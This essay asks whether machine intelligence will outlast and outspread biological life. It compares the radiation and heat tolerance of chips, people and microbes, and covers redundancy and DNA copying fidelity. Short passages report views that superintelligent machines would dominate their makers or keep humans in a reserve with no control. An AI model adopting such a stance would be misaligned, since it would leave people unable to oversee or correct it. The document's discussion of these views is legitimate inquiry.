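# Whether machine intelligence will outlast biological life and spread through the universe, and whether humans can survive alongside it

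## The claim that machines will outlast and outspread biological life

Since the nineteenth century, some writers, engineers and astronomers have argued that thinking machines will take over from living things, last far longer, and reach places where no animal could live. They mean electronic intelligences, which are minds that run on manufactured hardware such as computer chips. A civilisation whose leading minds are no longer living organisms is usually called postbiological. Some of these writers welcome the change and others dread it, but most say little about whether humans could go on living beside minds much more capable than their own, which is the other half of the subject.

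### From Butler's letter to Moravec's "mind children"

The claim is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. Butler treated the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as early types of "mechanical life", and applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to the machines that followed. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals and plants, and that people were spending more and more of their lives tending them. He suggested that machines might eventually replace humans as the dominant species.

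It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He reworked the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in the preface to the second edition he hinted that those chapters showed how people misuse arguments from analogy. His original argument deserves the same caution. Its evidence was that machines were improving faster than living things, which does not show that machines will win, especially while humans still build and repair them.

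A century after Butler wrote about machines on Earth, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway extended his idea to space in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966). The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, quotes their conclusion that any biological society which builds very clever machines will have to accept being "completely dominated and controlled" by them. They saw just one way to avoid this, which was to keep the automata well below their makers in intelligence and to destroy them, or wipe their memories, at regular intervals. The book had little influence. In the same year, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published a much more famous book on the same subject, which mostly assumed that aliens would be biological. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) also continued to look for biological beings who used radio.

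Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the prediction almost cheerfully. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then surpass them, in a world where "the human race has been swept away by the tide of cultural change". He thought of the machines as offspring that people could be proud of. As a precedent, he suggested that RNA or DNA may have replaced a more primitive system, such as clay, and he expected robots to replace genes in the same way. The clay theory is a conjecture, so the precedent is weak evidence.

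### Dick's argument for a postbiological universe

Dick turned these predictions about Earth into an argument about everywhere. By a postbiological universe he means one in which most intelligence has moved beyond flesh and blood. (It cannot mean a universe with no biological minds at all, since humans are a counterexample.)

He begins by estimating how old other civilisations could be. He takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. He also assumes that intelligence needs about five billion years to evolve after that, roughly as long as it took here. The first civilisations could therefore have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. The estimates he collects from other astronomers range from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years.

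A civilisation that began that long ago may also have ended long ago, so Dick next needs its lifetime, L. This is the last term in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by further factors (how many have planets, how many of those planets develop life, and so on up to technology) and then by L. If the terms before L multiply to about one new civilisation a year, the number of civilisations at any moment is about equal to L in years.

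Nobody knows L, the lifetime of a technological civilisation. Humans are the only known case, and they show only that L is at least about 100 years, counting from the start of radio. Sagan and Frank Drake generally assumed something near a million years. According to Dick, an impact bad enough to bring down civilisation occurs perhaps every 300,000 years, and an extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs occurs every few tens of millions of years. He puts L between 100 years and tens of millions of years if civilisations cannot overcome such events, but it could reach billions if they can, through ingenuity or by settling a self-sufficient group in space.

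The argument that old civilisations would become artificial depends on culture, which changes much faster than genes do. Dick says the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while almost everything people do with it has. Even after a few thousand years, then, what a civilisation looks like depends on how its culture develops. Dick proposes a rule for this development, which he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that the effort to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main force in a culture's development, and that people will use any way they find to raise intelligence. His reasoning is that societies compete, so one that passes up the chance puts itself in danger. Genetic engineering might raise intelligence too, but Dick thinks the structure of the human brain limits how far that can go, which leaves artificial intelligence (AI) as the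 main way to raise it.

Dick classifies civilisations by L, which he counts in years from the start of their age of electronic computers. A civilisation with an L under 100 years is biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it is a hybrid, with cyborgs (part human, part machine) and genetically engineered people, and beyond 1,000 years it is postbiological. On Earth, the computer age began at nearly the same time as radio, so humans are now about at the border of the hybrid stage. Dick then compares a biological phase of roughly a thousand years with a possible lifetime of a billion years, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

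That figure assumes a typical lifetime of a billion years. With ten million years, which is within Dick's own range for civilisations that never learn to survive cosmic disasters, the same division gives one in ten thousand. With ten thousand years, it gives one in ten. Dick accepts that if civilisations usually destroy themselves within a few centuries, the universe is not postbiological at all.

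Dick also acknowledges that the middle of his argument has little support. He reviews the theories of cultural evolution available in 2003, finds none that is widely accepted, and says that this leaves him with "the extrapolation of current trends" and some very general evolutionary ideas. He adds that even a good theory would not predict the future of our own culture, let alone an alien one. In place of such a theory he uses the Intelligence Principle, which he does not derive from anything firmer.

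The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had argued that governments should regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature, and Dick grants that Moravec and others may underestimate such moral restraints. He replies that the objections may lose their impact as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but this assumes that societies cannot hold back, which is the point in dispute. Competition gives his reply some support, since a country that holds back may well lose to one that does not, though a whole species that agreed to hold back would have no rival at home. Beside the table, Dick writes that a civilisation older than 1,000 years has "almost certainly" made the transition. In his closing paragraph he writes only of a real possibility, perhaps a probability, and his evidence supports this weaker claim.

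He says surprisingly little about endurance. He reasons that postbiological minds would be modular, so they could repair and update themselves, and each machine could pass all its knowledge to the next. He calls this effective immortality. He adds that they would tolerate vacuum, temperature, radiation and acceleration better than living things do, citing MacGowan and Ordway's 1966 book but giving no figures.

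### Rees and Livio's physical reasons

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio write that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of living brains, and that humans may already be close to the limit. Electronic computers, they argue, have no such limit. Organic creatures also need the surface of a planet for the chemistry that gets life going, whereas a fully electronic mind would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere. It might even prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures. Rees and Livio therefore expect the most powerful minds to develop in deep space and keep evolving for billions of years. The organic phase that comes before them may have only a century or two left on Earth.

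Rees had already made much of this argument on his own in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), where he said more about engineering. He imagined large robotic fabricators building structures in space from material mined from asteroids or the Moon, and thought that every advance in AI and miniaturisation weakened the practical case for sending people. Journeys beyond the nearby stars take longer than a human lifetime, so he left them to "post-humans". He wrote that these could be silicon-based, or organic creatures that had overcome death or learned to hibernate.

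If the point about brains is right, machines could think better than people, but that would not necessarily make them last longer. Not needing air or water bears much more directly on survival, though a computer still needs power, a way to shed heat, and replacement parts. Neither essay works out how long the hardware would last in space or who would make the parts.

Rees and Livio offered their essay as a new way of thinking about the Fermi paradox. Over lunch at Los Alamos around 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where is everybody?" The galaxy is old enough for a single civilisation to have crossed it many times, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, make the puzzle harder. Each probe would build copies of itself from material it found on arrival and send them to other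 stars. If every probe made two copies, 37 rounds of copying would produce more than 100 billion probes, or about one for each star in the galaxy by a low estimate.

Dick summarises the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that spacefaring aliens do not exist, because they should have filled the galaxy within a few million years and they are not here. This is a problem for the view that machines spread easily, because the easier it is to spread, the harder it is to explain their absence. Rees and Livio answer that electronic minds may have no urge to expand.

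### Musk's bootloader

People who build AI have also taken up the claim. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, posted on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable". Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates the post to 3 August 2014, and the quotation site Quotewise gives the full wording. A boot loader is the small program that runs when a computer starts up, loads the main system and is then no longer needed. Superintelligence means an artificial mind much more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

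In 2014 Musk was describing a fear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported on 5 October that he had recast it, saying humanity's success could now include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still had concerns about safety. The new version warrants some caution because Musk has a business interest in sending hardware to space.

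Musk qualified this claim two months later, in an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December. A Chinese translation appeared in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview", 2026). He expected total digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he also said that nobody can yet be sure how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans at least adapt well to conditions on Earth, so people should remain as a last safeguard. This distinction between intelligence and robustness is unusual on this side of the debate, where Dick, Rees and Livio tend to treat the two as the same.

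### Three different claims

Writers who make this claim mean different things by it. The most modest version is that machines are better suited than humans to surviving and spreading in space. This is most of what Rees argues, and it is easy to believe, since an unprotected person dies within minutes in a vacuum.

The claim that machines are better suited to space than *any* form of life is much bolder than the claim that they are better suited than astronauts. It means comparing machines with dormant bacterial spores and with organisms that engineers have yet to design. Bacteria also build complete copies of themselves out of simple chemicals, which no computer does.

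The boldest claim is that only machines are suited to interstellar travel. Proving it would require ruling out hibernating travellers, engineered organisms, and robots that carry frozen cells or DNA and grow living things on arrival. Rees does not go this far, since he lists DNA samples and long-lived organic post-humans among the things that could travel between the stars.

"Suited" also covers several abilities that need not occur together. To survive and spread, something has to stay intact, copy itself, manufacture its own parts, cross enormous distances, find energy, and have some motive to expand. A present-day space probe can work for decades in a vacuum that would kill any animal, but it cannot make its own parts. Bacteria can double in under an hour, though they have no way to steer through space.

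### What coexistence means

Even the boldest claim does not settle whether humans will survive, since machines could fill the galaxy either way. Rees remarked in his Nautilus essay that the organic beings who started an alien machine lineage might still live on their home planet, or might have died out long ago.

Coexistence means that humans survive as a biological species beside advanced machines. The future described by the scientist James Lovelock qualifies, since his machines need living things to keep the planet cool. Moravec's does not, even if people are proud of the machines as their descendants. Neither does the one that the inventor Ray Kurzweil described in 1999, in which people willingly have their brains scanned and live on as uploads, copies of their minds running on computers.

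Humans might survive alongside machine intelligence without staying in charge. Musk described such a future in an October 2026 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, translated in Huxiu's earlier *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that once machines think far beyond human limits, it is no longer workable to demand that humans control everything. A superintelligence, he said, would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without bothering to rule them. People would survive but have no control over what happens to the reserve. In the December interview he said he would much prefer the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly AIs look after humans and help them to flourish. Life there is far better than in a reserve, but the machines are still the most powerful minds, and human comfort depends on their goodwill.

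## How well chips and living bodies withstand space and time

Dick, Rees and Livio expected machines to last longer in space than living things, but none of them compared the two in numbers. Radiation tolerance is fairly easy to compare, because the doses absorbed by a chip, a person and a bacterium can all be measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram. Wear, heat and age are harder to compare, and the evidence on them is patchier.

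### What radiation does to a chip and to a cell

Most of the steady radiation in deep space consists of galactic cosmic rays, atomic nuclei that arrive from outside the solar system at close to the speed of light. About 87% are protons, 12% are helium nuclei and 1% are heavier. The Sun adds bursts of radiation. A fast nucleus passing through matter knocks electrons off the atoms along its path, and the resulting damage depends on the material.

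A chip is made of transistors, switches that a voltage controls through a thin layer of insulation. When radiation knocks electrons loose in the silicon, the charge drains away harmlessly, but in the insulation some of it gets stuck. The trapped charge builds up over the years, shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches, and lets current leak until the circuit fails.

A single particle can also cause an immediate fault. If it leaves enough charge in a memory cell, it changes a stored 1 to a 0 without damaging the hardware. Other strikes crash the whole system, and the worst can cause a short circuit that burns out a part.

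Engineers protect chips with special materials and layouts, with error-correcting codes, or by building a circuit three times and taking a majority vote. Voting more than triples the area and power a circuit needs (Ma and Bloom, 2026, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*), so designers often protect dense memory with error-correcting codes instead. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) describes hardened chips as costly, slower and several generations behind ordinary ones. These methods prevent or hide faults, but they do not remove the trapped charge. Heating a chip can drive some of it out, and engineers are working on devices that would heat themselves to do this.

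In a cell, the same particles break molecules. They deposit far more energy than it takes to break the bonds in DNA, as Hassler, Zeitlin and colleagues (2013) explain in *Mars' Surface Radiation Environment Measured with the Mars Science Laboratory's Curiosity Rover*. They also split water into reactive fragments that damage DNA. A break through both strands is the most dangerous damage, because it leaves the cell no intact strand to copy at that spot.

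Living cells can repair radiation damage to their DNA. Human cells rejoin most double-strand breaks within hours, though sometimes wrongly, which can lead to cancer. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* is much better at repair. It keeps several copies of its genome, and after radiation breaks them into hundreds of pieces, it uses the overlaps between the pieces to reassemble a complete genome. Some tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, also make a protein that shields their DNA. Repair needs energy and water, so it stops when an organism is dormant.

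### Google's proton-beam test

Google published the first radiation test of a high-end AI chip in November 2025, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary data-centre hardware could work on satellites. They used a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons at Trillium, a chip Google uses to train and run AI models, while it ran at full power. The main heatsink was in the way, so they aimed the beam from below, through a thin sheet of aluminium, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. During the test, the chip ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

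The team expected a chip in low Earth orbit, behind shielding equal to a centimetre of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (1.5 Gy) a year, or 7.5 Gy over a five-year mission. The stacks of fast memory beside the processor were the weakest part, and began to show irregularities after 20 Gy, nearly three times the mission dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 150 Gy, the most that any single chip received. No part failed permanently from accumulated dose, so the dose that would cause permanent failure is unknown.

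Single-particle faults were much more common. The chip produced a wrong result without reporting an error about once every 17 rad (0.17 Gy), which in orbit would be about nine silent errors a year for each chip. For a chip that answers one query a second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the risk at roughly one bad answer in three million, which they think is probably acceptable. They are less sure about training, which runs for weeks or months and builds each step on the last. The memory also had errors that its built-in codes could detect but not correct, about once every 44 rad. The server's main processor and its memory each crashed or restarted about once every 400 to 450 rad, or about once every three years in orbit.

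These results are good for a chip not designed for space, but the test had limits. At its highest setting, the beam could deliver the whole five-year dose in 45 seconds, so the test did not measure the effects of ageing. It also used only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei. These are rare but leave denser tracks, which can flip several neighbouring bits at once. Google plans a test in orbit, and *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) gave early 2027 as the target for launching two prototype satellites.

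### Chips, people and microbes on one scale

Without medical treatment, a whole-body dose of about 4 Gy received within a short time kills roughly half of people. Trillium kept working after nearly 40 times that dose. The figures for other chips below come from *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (2022), a study of very fast miniature probes.

| | Dose (Gy) | Effect |
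|---|---|---|
| Person | about 4 | Kills about half, without treatment |
| Trillium's memory | 20 | First irregularities |
| Typical commercial chip | about 100 | Usual limit |
| Rest of the Trillium chip | 150 | Still working at the highest dose tested |
| Hardiest tardigrades | about 4,000 to 5,000 | Kills about half; much lower doses cause sterility |
| *D. radiodurans* | about 5,000 | Nearly all cells survive |
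| Radiation-hardened chip | over 10,000 | Still working |
| Chips made for particle accelerators | over 100,000 a year | Still working |

An ordinary chip holds up far better than a person but far worse than a bacterium. Hardened chips do at least as well as the bacterium, but they are the slow, older designs that van Berkel rules out for large-scale AI in orbit because of cost.

The last comparison also slightly overstates the chip's resilience. About a third of *D. radiodurans* cells survive 15,000 Gy and can grow back into a full colony within days, whereas a chip that lost two thirds of its transistors would be useless.

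### A century and a millennium in deep space

Radiation builds up more slowly on a long voyage than in a beam. A detector on the Curiosity rover took radiation readings inside the spacecraft during its 253-day cruise to Mars in 2011 and 2012. A scientist at the Southwest Research Institute, which led the work, compared the accumulated dose to a whole-body CT scan every five or six days (SwRI, 2013).

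*Variations of dose rate observed by MSL/RAD in transit to Mars* (Guo, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2015) reports an average radiation dose in quiet periods of 332 millionths of a gray a day in silicon and 461 in a plastic that resembles human tissue. Silicon absorbs less energy per kilogram from the same particles, so a chip would receive a lower dose than a person on the same ship. Over a year, the dose would be 0.12 gray for the chip and 0.17 gray for the person or a microbe. These figures exclude solar storms, which briefly raised the rate more than twentyfold.

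| | After 100 years (Gy) | After 1,000 years (Gy) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, at the rate on Curiosity's cruise | 12 | 121 |
| Person or microbe, at the same rate | 17 | 168 |
| Chip, with no protection from the Sun's magnetic field | 23 | 229 |
| Person or microbe, with no such protection | 28 | 277 |

A dose of 17 Gy is about four times what would kill a person if received all at once. If the dose were spread over a century, the body would repair much of the damage, and the main danger would be cancer and other slow disease. Cosmic rays do more harm per gray than X-rays, so radiation scientists multiply the dose by a quality factor to get a figure in sieverts. On this cruise the factor was 3.82, which gave 1.84 thousandths of a sievert a day.

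At that rate, an astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 0.6 sieverts in about eleven months. This is only a rough guide, because NASA calculates the limit organ by organ, and *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns against comparing it directly with a detector reading. The long-term risk is also poorly known, since few people have received this kind of radiation. The millennium column matters only for a line of descendants, each of whom would receive about 5 Gy in a generation of 30 years.

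After about 165 years, the chip would reach the dose at which Trillium's memory became irregular. It would have absorbed six times that dose after 1,000 years, slightly less than the processor received in the proton beam. If cosmic rays caused silent errors at the same rate per gray as the protons did, they would cause about 70 in the first century. The processor might last 1,000 years if radiation were the only hazard, but its memory might be unreliable for most of that time.

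The dormant microbe does best, even though it cannot repair itself while dormant. A dose of 168 Gy would kill a good share of ordinary bacteria such as *E. coli*, but hardly any *D. radiodurans*, which would need about 30,000 years to accumulate 5,000 Gy. But Hassler and colleagues report that even *D. radiodurans* would die out in the top few metres of Martian ground within a few million years. If changes in climate occasionally woke the cells, they could repair the accumulated damage and begin the next dormant period without it.

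Radiation is stronger between the stars, because the Sun's magnetic field, carried outward by the solar wind, keeps many of the slower cosmic rays out of the solar system. When Voyager 1 neared the edge of this shielded region in August 2012, galactic cosmic rays rose to as much as twice their earlier level, SciTechDaily reported. The lower half of the table uses a straight line that Guo and colleagues fitted to their readings, extended to the point where the Sun gives no protection. These numbers are only a rough indication, because that point is well outside the range they measured, and a second curve they fitted to the same readings rises towards infinity there. At the rate in the table, a chip would get about 7 Gy in 30 years. The 2022 study of fast probes gave a lower figure, about 2 Gy, because it counted only protons above a fairly high energy.

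Shielding can change all of these results. About three metres below the surface of Mars, the rock's natural radioactivity replaces cosmic rays as the main source of radiation, giving about a millionth of a gray a day. Even twice that rate would add up to less than 1 gray over 1,000 years. Metres of rock would therefore protect a crew inside a hollowed-out asteroid from cosmic rays, but would make the ship extremely heavy.

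### Voyager and the ways that hardware wears out

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the best evidence of how long a machine can keep working in deep space. It is now one light-day from Earth, about 26 billion kilometres. It gets electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, about a third of which has gone. Its power supply falls by about 4 watts a year, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Engineers have switched off most of its ten instruments. In September 2026 they switched from three devices to others that use less power, all at once, while keeping the spacecraft warm enough to work. Otherwise they would have had to switch off another instrument as early as mid-2027.

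The Voyager mission may end before its power runs out. In *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026), Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division in charge of Voyager, said that power was probably one of his last concerns. He was more worried about a diaphragm that is breaking up inside a fuel tank, because its fragments could block the thrusters that keep the antenna pointed at Earth.

Voyager 1 went silent for two days in October. On 14 November its team noticed that it had stopped sending science and engineering data (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026), and at the end of the month its radio signal still carried no such data. The project manager expected to fix this, as engineers had fixed a similar fault that began in 2023.

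Voyager has lasted forty-nine years, which is remarkable for any machine, but people on Earth have repeatedly had to diagnose its faults and find ways around them. Its 1970s electronics are also a poor guide to how a modern AI chip would age, because their parts are large and simple.

Modern chips wear out even without radiation. The current in a chip's thin metal wires slowly pushes atoms along until a gap opens, an effect called electromigration. The insulation in the transistors also degrades under voltage until it breaks down. Engineers usually estimate the life of the wires with a formula that James Black, an engineer at Motorola, developed in the 1960s:

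$$t = A\,J^{-n}\,e^{E/kT}$$

Here *t* is the typical lifetime, *J* is the current per unit of wire cross-section, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, and engineers find *A* and *n* by experiment. Lifetime depends strongly on temperature because *T* is in the exponent. With *E* at 0.9 electronvolts, a common value for copper wiring, cooling a chip from 97°C to 27°C makes its wires last about 700 times longer, so a wire that would fail after 10 years could in principle last 7,000.

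However, some kinds of transistor damage get worse in the cold, and the formula does not cover solder joints, connectors or pumps. Cooling is also harder in space, where a machine can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 27°C has to be 2.3 times as large as one at 97°C to shed the same heat.

On Earth, technicians replace chips that fail. This is normally impossible in orbit, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, so designers have to send spares from the start. A human body replaces many of its own parts, which is why it can last 80 years without outside repair. But it too eventually wears out, and the longest life on record is 122 years.

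### Heat and cold

Machines have their clearest advantage over living things in heat. Ordinary silicon chips stop working somewhere above 200°C, because heat frees so many electrons that the transistors can no longer switch off. Silicon carbide holds its electrons more tightly, so chips made from it can run hotter. In 2016, engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center ran silicon carbide circuits for 521 hours in a chamber that reproduced the surface of Venus, at about 460°C and more than 90 times Earth's air pressure. A later test lasted 60 days. No known organism grows above about 122°C, the record set by a microbe from a deep-sea vent.

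The Venus circuits had at most a few hundred transistors, though, while a large AI chip has tens of billions. They show that a sensor or a radio could work on Venus, but they don't come close to the complexity an AI would need.

Electronics can work far below freezing if they are designed for it, and dried tardigrades have survived temperatures close to absolute zero. But a chip can keep computing in the cold, while a dried tardigrade stays inactive until it is warmed and rehydrated.

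### How long life and data can wait

Some organisms seem able to stay dormant for very long periods, but the most extreme cases are disputed. In 2000 Russell Vreeland and two colleagues reported that they had grown a bacterium from a drop of brine inside a salt crystal about 250 million years old. Critics pointed out that its DNA was almost the same as that of bacteria alive today, although evolution over that time should have made them quite different. They suspected that the microbe was a modern contaminant, or that the brine had entered the crystal long after it formed.

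Radiation is another reason for doubt. At a millionth of a gray a day, the rate deep in Martian rock, a cell would absorb about 90,000 grays over 250 million years. Salt can be less radioactive than rock, but a cell that never repaired itself would need a crystal with very little radioactivity to survive that long.

A later case is more convincing. In 2020 Yuki Morono and colleagues revived microbes from clay under the South Pacific seabed, some of it 101.5 million years old. The clay's age is not much in doubt, but it contained oxygen and a trace of food, so the cells may have been living extremely slowly all that time, repairing themselves and perhaps dividing. If so, they were a very old community rather than individual cells that had lain dormant for 100 million years.

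The oldest animals in this comparison are nematodes, tiny worms that scientists thawed from Siberian permafrost. A 2023 study dated worms of one species to about 46,000 years ago. The date comes from radiocarbon in plant remains around the worms, not the worms themselves, so sceptics think younger worms could have got into the sample. The researchers answer that the sample came from deep, permanently frozen ground. Radiation doesn't rule out such an age, since 46,000 years at the Martian rate comes to only 17 Gy, and worms can survive much more.

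Adult humans cannot wait like this, but human embryos can for decades. In 2025 a baby was born from an embryo frozen for more than 30 years. But a frozen embryo cannot repair itself, and early embryos are sensitive to radiation. At the dose rate on Curiosity's cruise, one would absorb 4 Gy of radiation in about 24 years. A ship carrying embryos between the stars would need thick shielding, even though they need no food or air.

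A machine can also wait by switching itself off and keeping its data in storage, but common storage media are short-lived. Flash memory holds each bit as trapped charge, which leaks away, and the industry standard requires a worn consumer drive to keep its data for only a year without power. Magnetic tape lasts for about 30 years.

Glass may last far longer. Researchers at the University of Southampton write data into silica glass with a laser, and they estimate that the data would last for billions of years even at 190°C. Microsoft's Project Silica estimates that its glass plates would last more than 10,000 years. Both estimates were made by heating the glass strongly for a short time and calculating how much slower it would decay at lower temperatures, so they hold only if no other kind of damage destroys the data sooner.

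DNA is also a serious candidate for long-term data storage. A group in Zurich sealed it in tiny glass beads and estimated from heating tests that data in it could last about two million years at −18°C. Scientists have read DNA fragments about that old from frozen ground in Greenland, which gives the estimate some support. Like glass plates, though, DNA does nothing until a working machine or a living cell reads it.

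### Which version of the claim survives

The evidence clearly supports the modest claim that machines are better suited to space than humans are. An ordinary AI chip can withstand many times the radiation dose that would kill a person, and it needs no air, water or food. But humans could live for generations shielded by a few metres of rock, so machines' advantage is mostly in weight and cost.

Machines can stay active in a vacuum or in the heat of Venus, where every known organism is dormant or dead. This matters a great deal for a mind, which is of little use while inactive. But the broader claim that machines are better suited to space than any form of life is too strong. The bacterium *D. radiodurans* withstands over 30 times the highest radiation dose that Google gave its Trillium chip, and dormant microbes have probably outlasted every computer ever built by thousands of years.

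Working bodies wear out within decades, as do working chips unless they run very cool. Neither will stay active for thousands of years through durability alone. Musk's doubt about the robustness of digital intelligence therefore looks reasonable for today's hardware.

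## Copying, backing up and correcting errors

Chips wear out within decades, but a program can be copied to a new chip before the old one fails. This is the main reason to think a machine mind could last much longer than any machine it runs on.

### Hinton's two kinds of computer

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that a digital neural network is immortal in the sense that it can survive the loss of any one machine. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. On a digital computer, the weights are a file, and any suitable machine that loads the file will run exactly the same model.

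An analog computer works with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, and no two analog chips behave exactly alike. A network can learn to use one chip's quirks, but its weights would then be of little use on another. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware, as it does with brains. An older analog computer could train a newer one to imitate its outputs, but this is "a slow and painful process".

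Digital copies can share what they learn much faster than people can. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and compute a change to each weight. The changes are then averaged and applied to every copy. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy, whereas a neuron in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in anyone else's.

Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Human speech carries about 40 bits a second, so it would take about 800 years to say that much aloud. (The comparison flatters the machines, since many of those bits are tiny adjustments that teach very little.)

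Exact copying, backup and error correction require high energy use and very precise manufacturing, as Hinton concedes. Digital circuits have to force every signal clearly to one of two levels. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that hardware can become more efficient only by using its own physics to do the computation, which ties each network to one device. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a high-end AI chip can use a thousand. A mortal mind, which dies with its hardware, might therefore suit a small probe with little power better than a digital one.

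### How long backups last

A digital mind lasts only as long as its file is stored somewhere and a working machine can read it. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and so lasts 100 years on average. If nobody replaces failed copies, the last of three will last only about 183 years on average.

Now suppose someone checks the copies once a year and replaces any that have failed. The data would then disappear only if all three copies failed in the same year, a one-in-a-million chance. Most of the benefit comes from replacement, which requires a supply of new hardware.

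### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Backups protect stored data, but a mind also has to compute correctly. John von Neumann gave five lectures on this problem at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. They were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His simplest method was a majority vote among three machines, which some radiation-hardened circuits also use.

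If each machine fails with probability *p*, the vote goes wrong when exactly two machines fail or when all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When *p* is 1%, the vote fails roughly once in 3,400 calculations instead of once in 100. When *p* is 50%, voting makes no difference, and above that it makes errors more likely.

The formula holds only if the failures are independent, a condition that von Neumann stated. If one failure in ten has a cause that hits all three machines at once, the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would with independent failures. Adding more machines cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

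The part that counts the votes can also fail. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described this as a "Who will watch the watchman" problem in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold errors at a steady level if each vote-counter errs less than one time in six. If it errs more often, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. For a general circuit, his proof needed parts that err less than 0.73% of the time. His method also roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in a calculation, so 160 steps would have taken more parts than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

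Von Neumann's more practical scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a large bundle. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Extra circuits between the steps shuffle the wires and push each bundle back towards having a signal on all of its wires or none. With parts that err once in 200 operations, he estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding a quarter more wires to each bundle would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable.

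Once parts are good enough, a little extra redundancy can make a system much more reliable. Modern transistors are so much better than the parts von Neumann imagined that computers need far less redundancy. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to find and correct any single flipped bit.

Redundancy is much less useful against wear. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied parts that break permanently. If computers fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, their formula implies that a group of three that vote on each result lasts only five-sixths as long on average as a single computer, because the group stops working once two have failed. The group is more reliable at first, but loses this advantage after about 69% of a single computer's average life.

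Lyons and Vanderkulk got better results by dividing the computer into 60 modules and tripling each one. This raised its chance of running for one average lifetime from 37% to 95%. That would be valuable on a short mission, but a machine meant to run for thousands of years would still need new parts.

### How accurately life copies itself

Life also stores digital information, as sequences of four chemical letters in DNA. Cells copy DNA in stages that resemble an engineer's error correction. An enzyme called a polymerase adds letters to the new strand and usually rejects wrong ones. Most polymerases also proofread, cutting out a wrong letter before they go on. Other proteins later search the finished DNA for mismatched pairs and repair them. The first three rows of the table use estimates from *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018).

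| Copying process | Wrong letters |
|---|---|
| Polymerase alone | 1 in 10,000 to 100,000 |
| With proofreading | 1 in 1 million to 100 million |
| With mismatch repair as well | 1 in 100 million to 10 billion |
| *E. coli*, per generation | 1 in 11 billion |
| Humans, from parent to child | 1 in 90 million |

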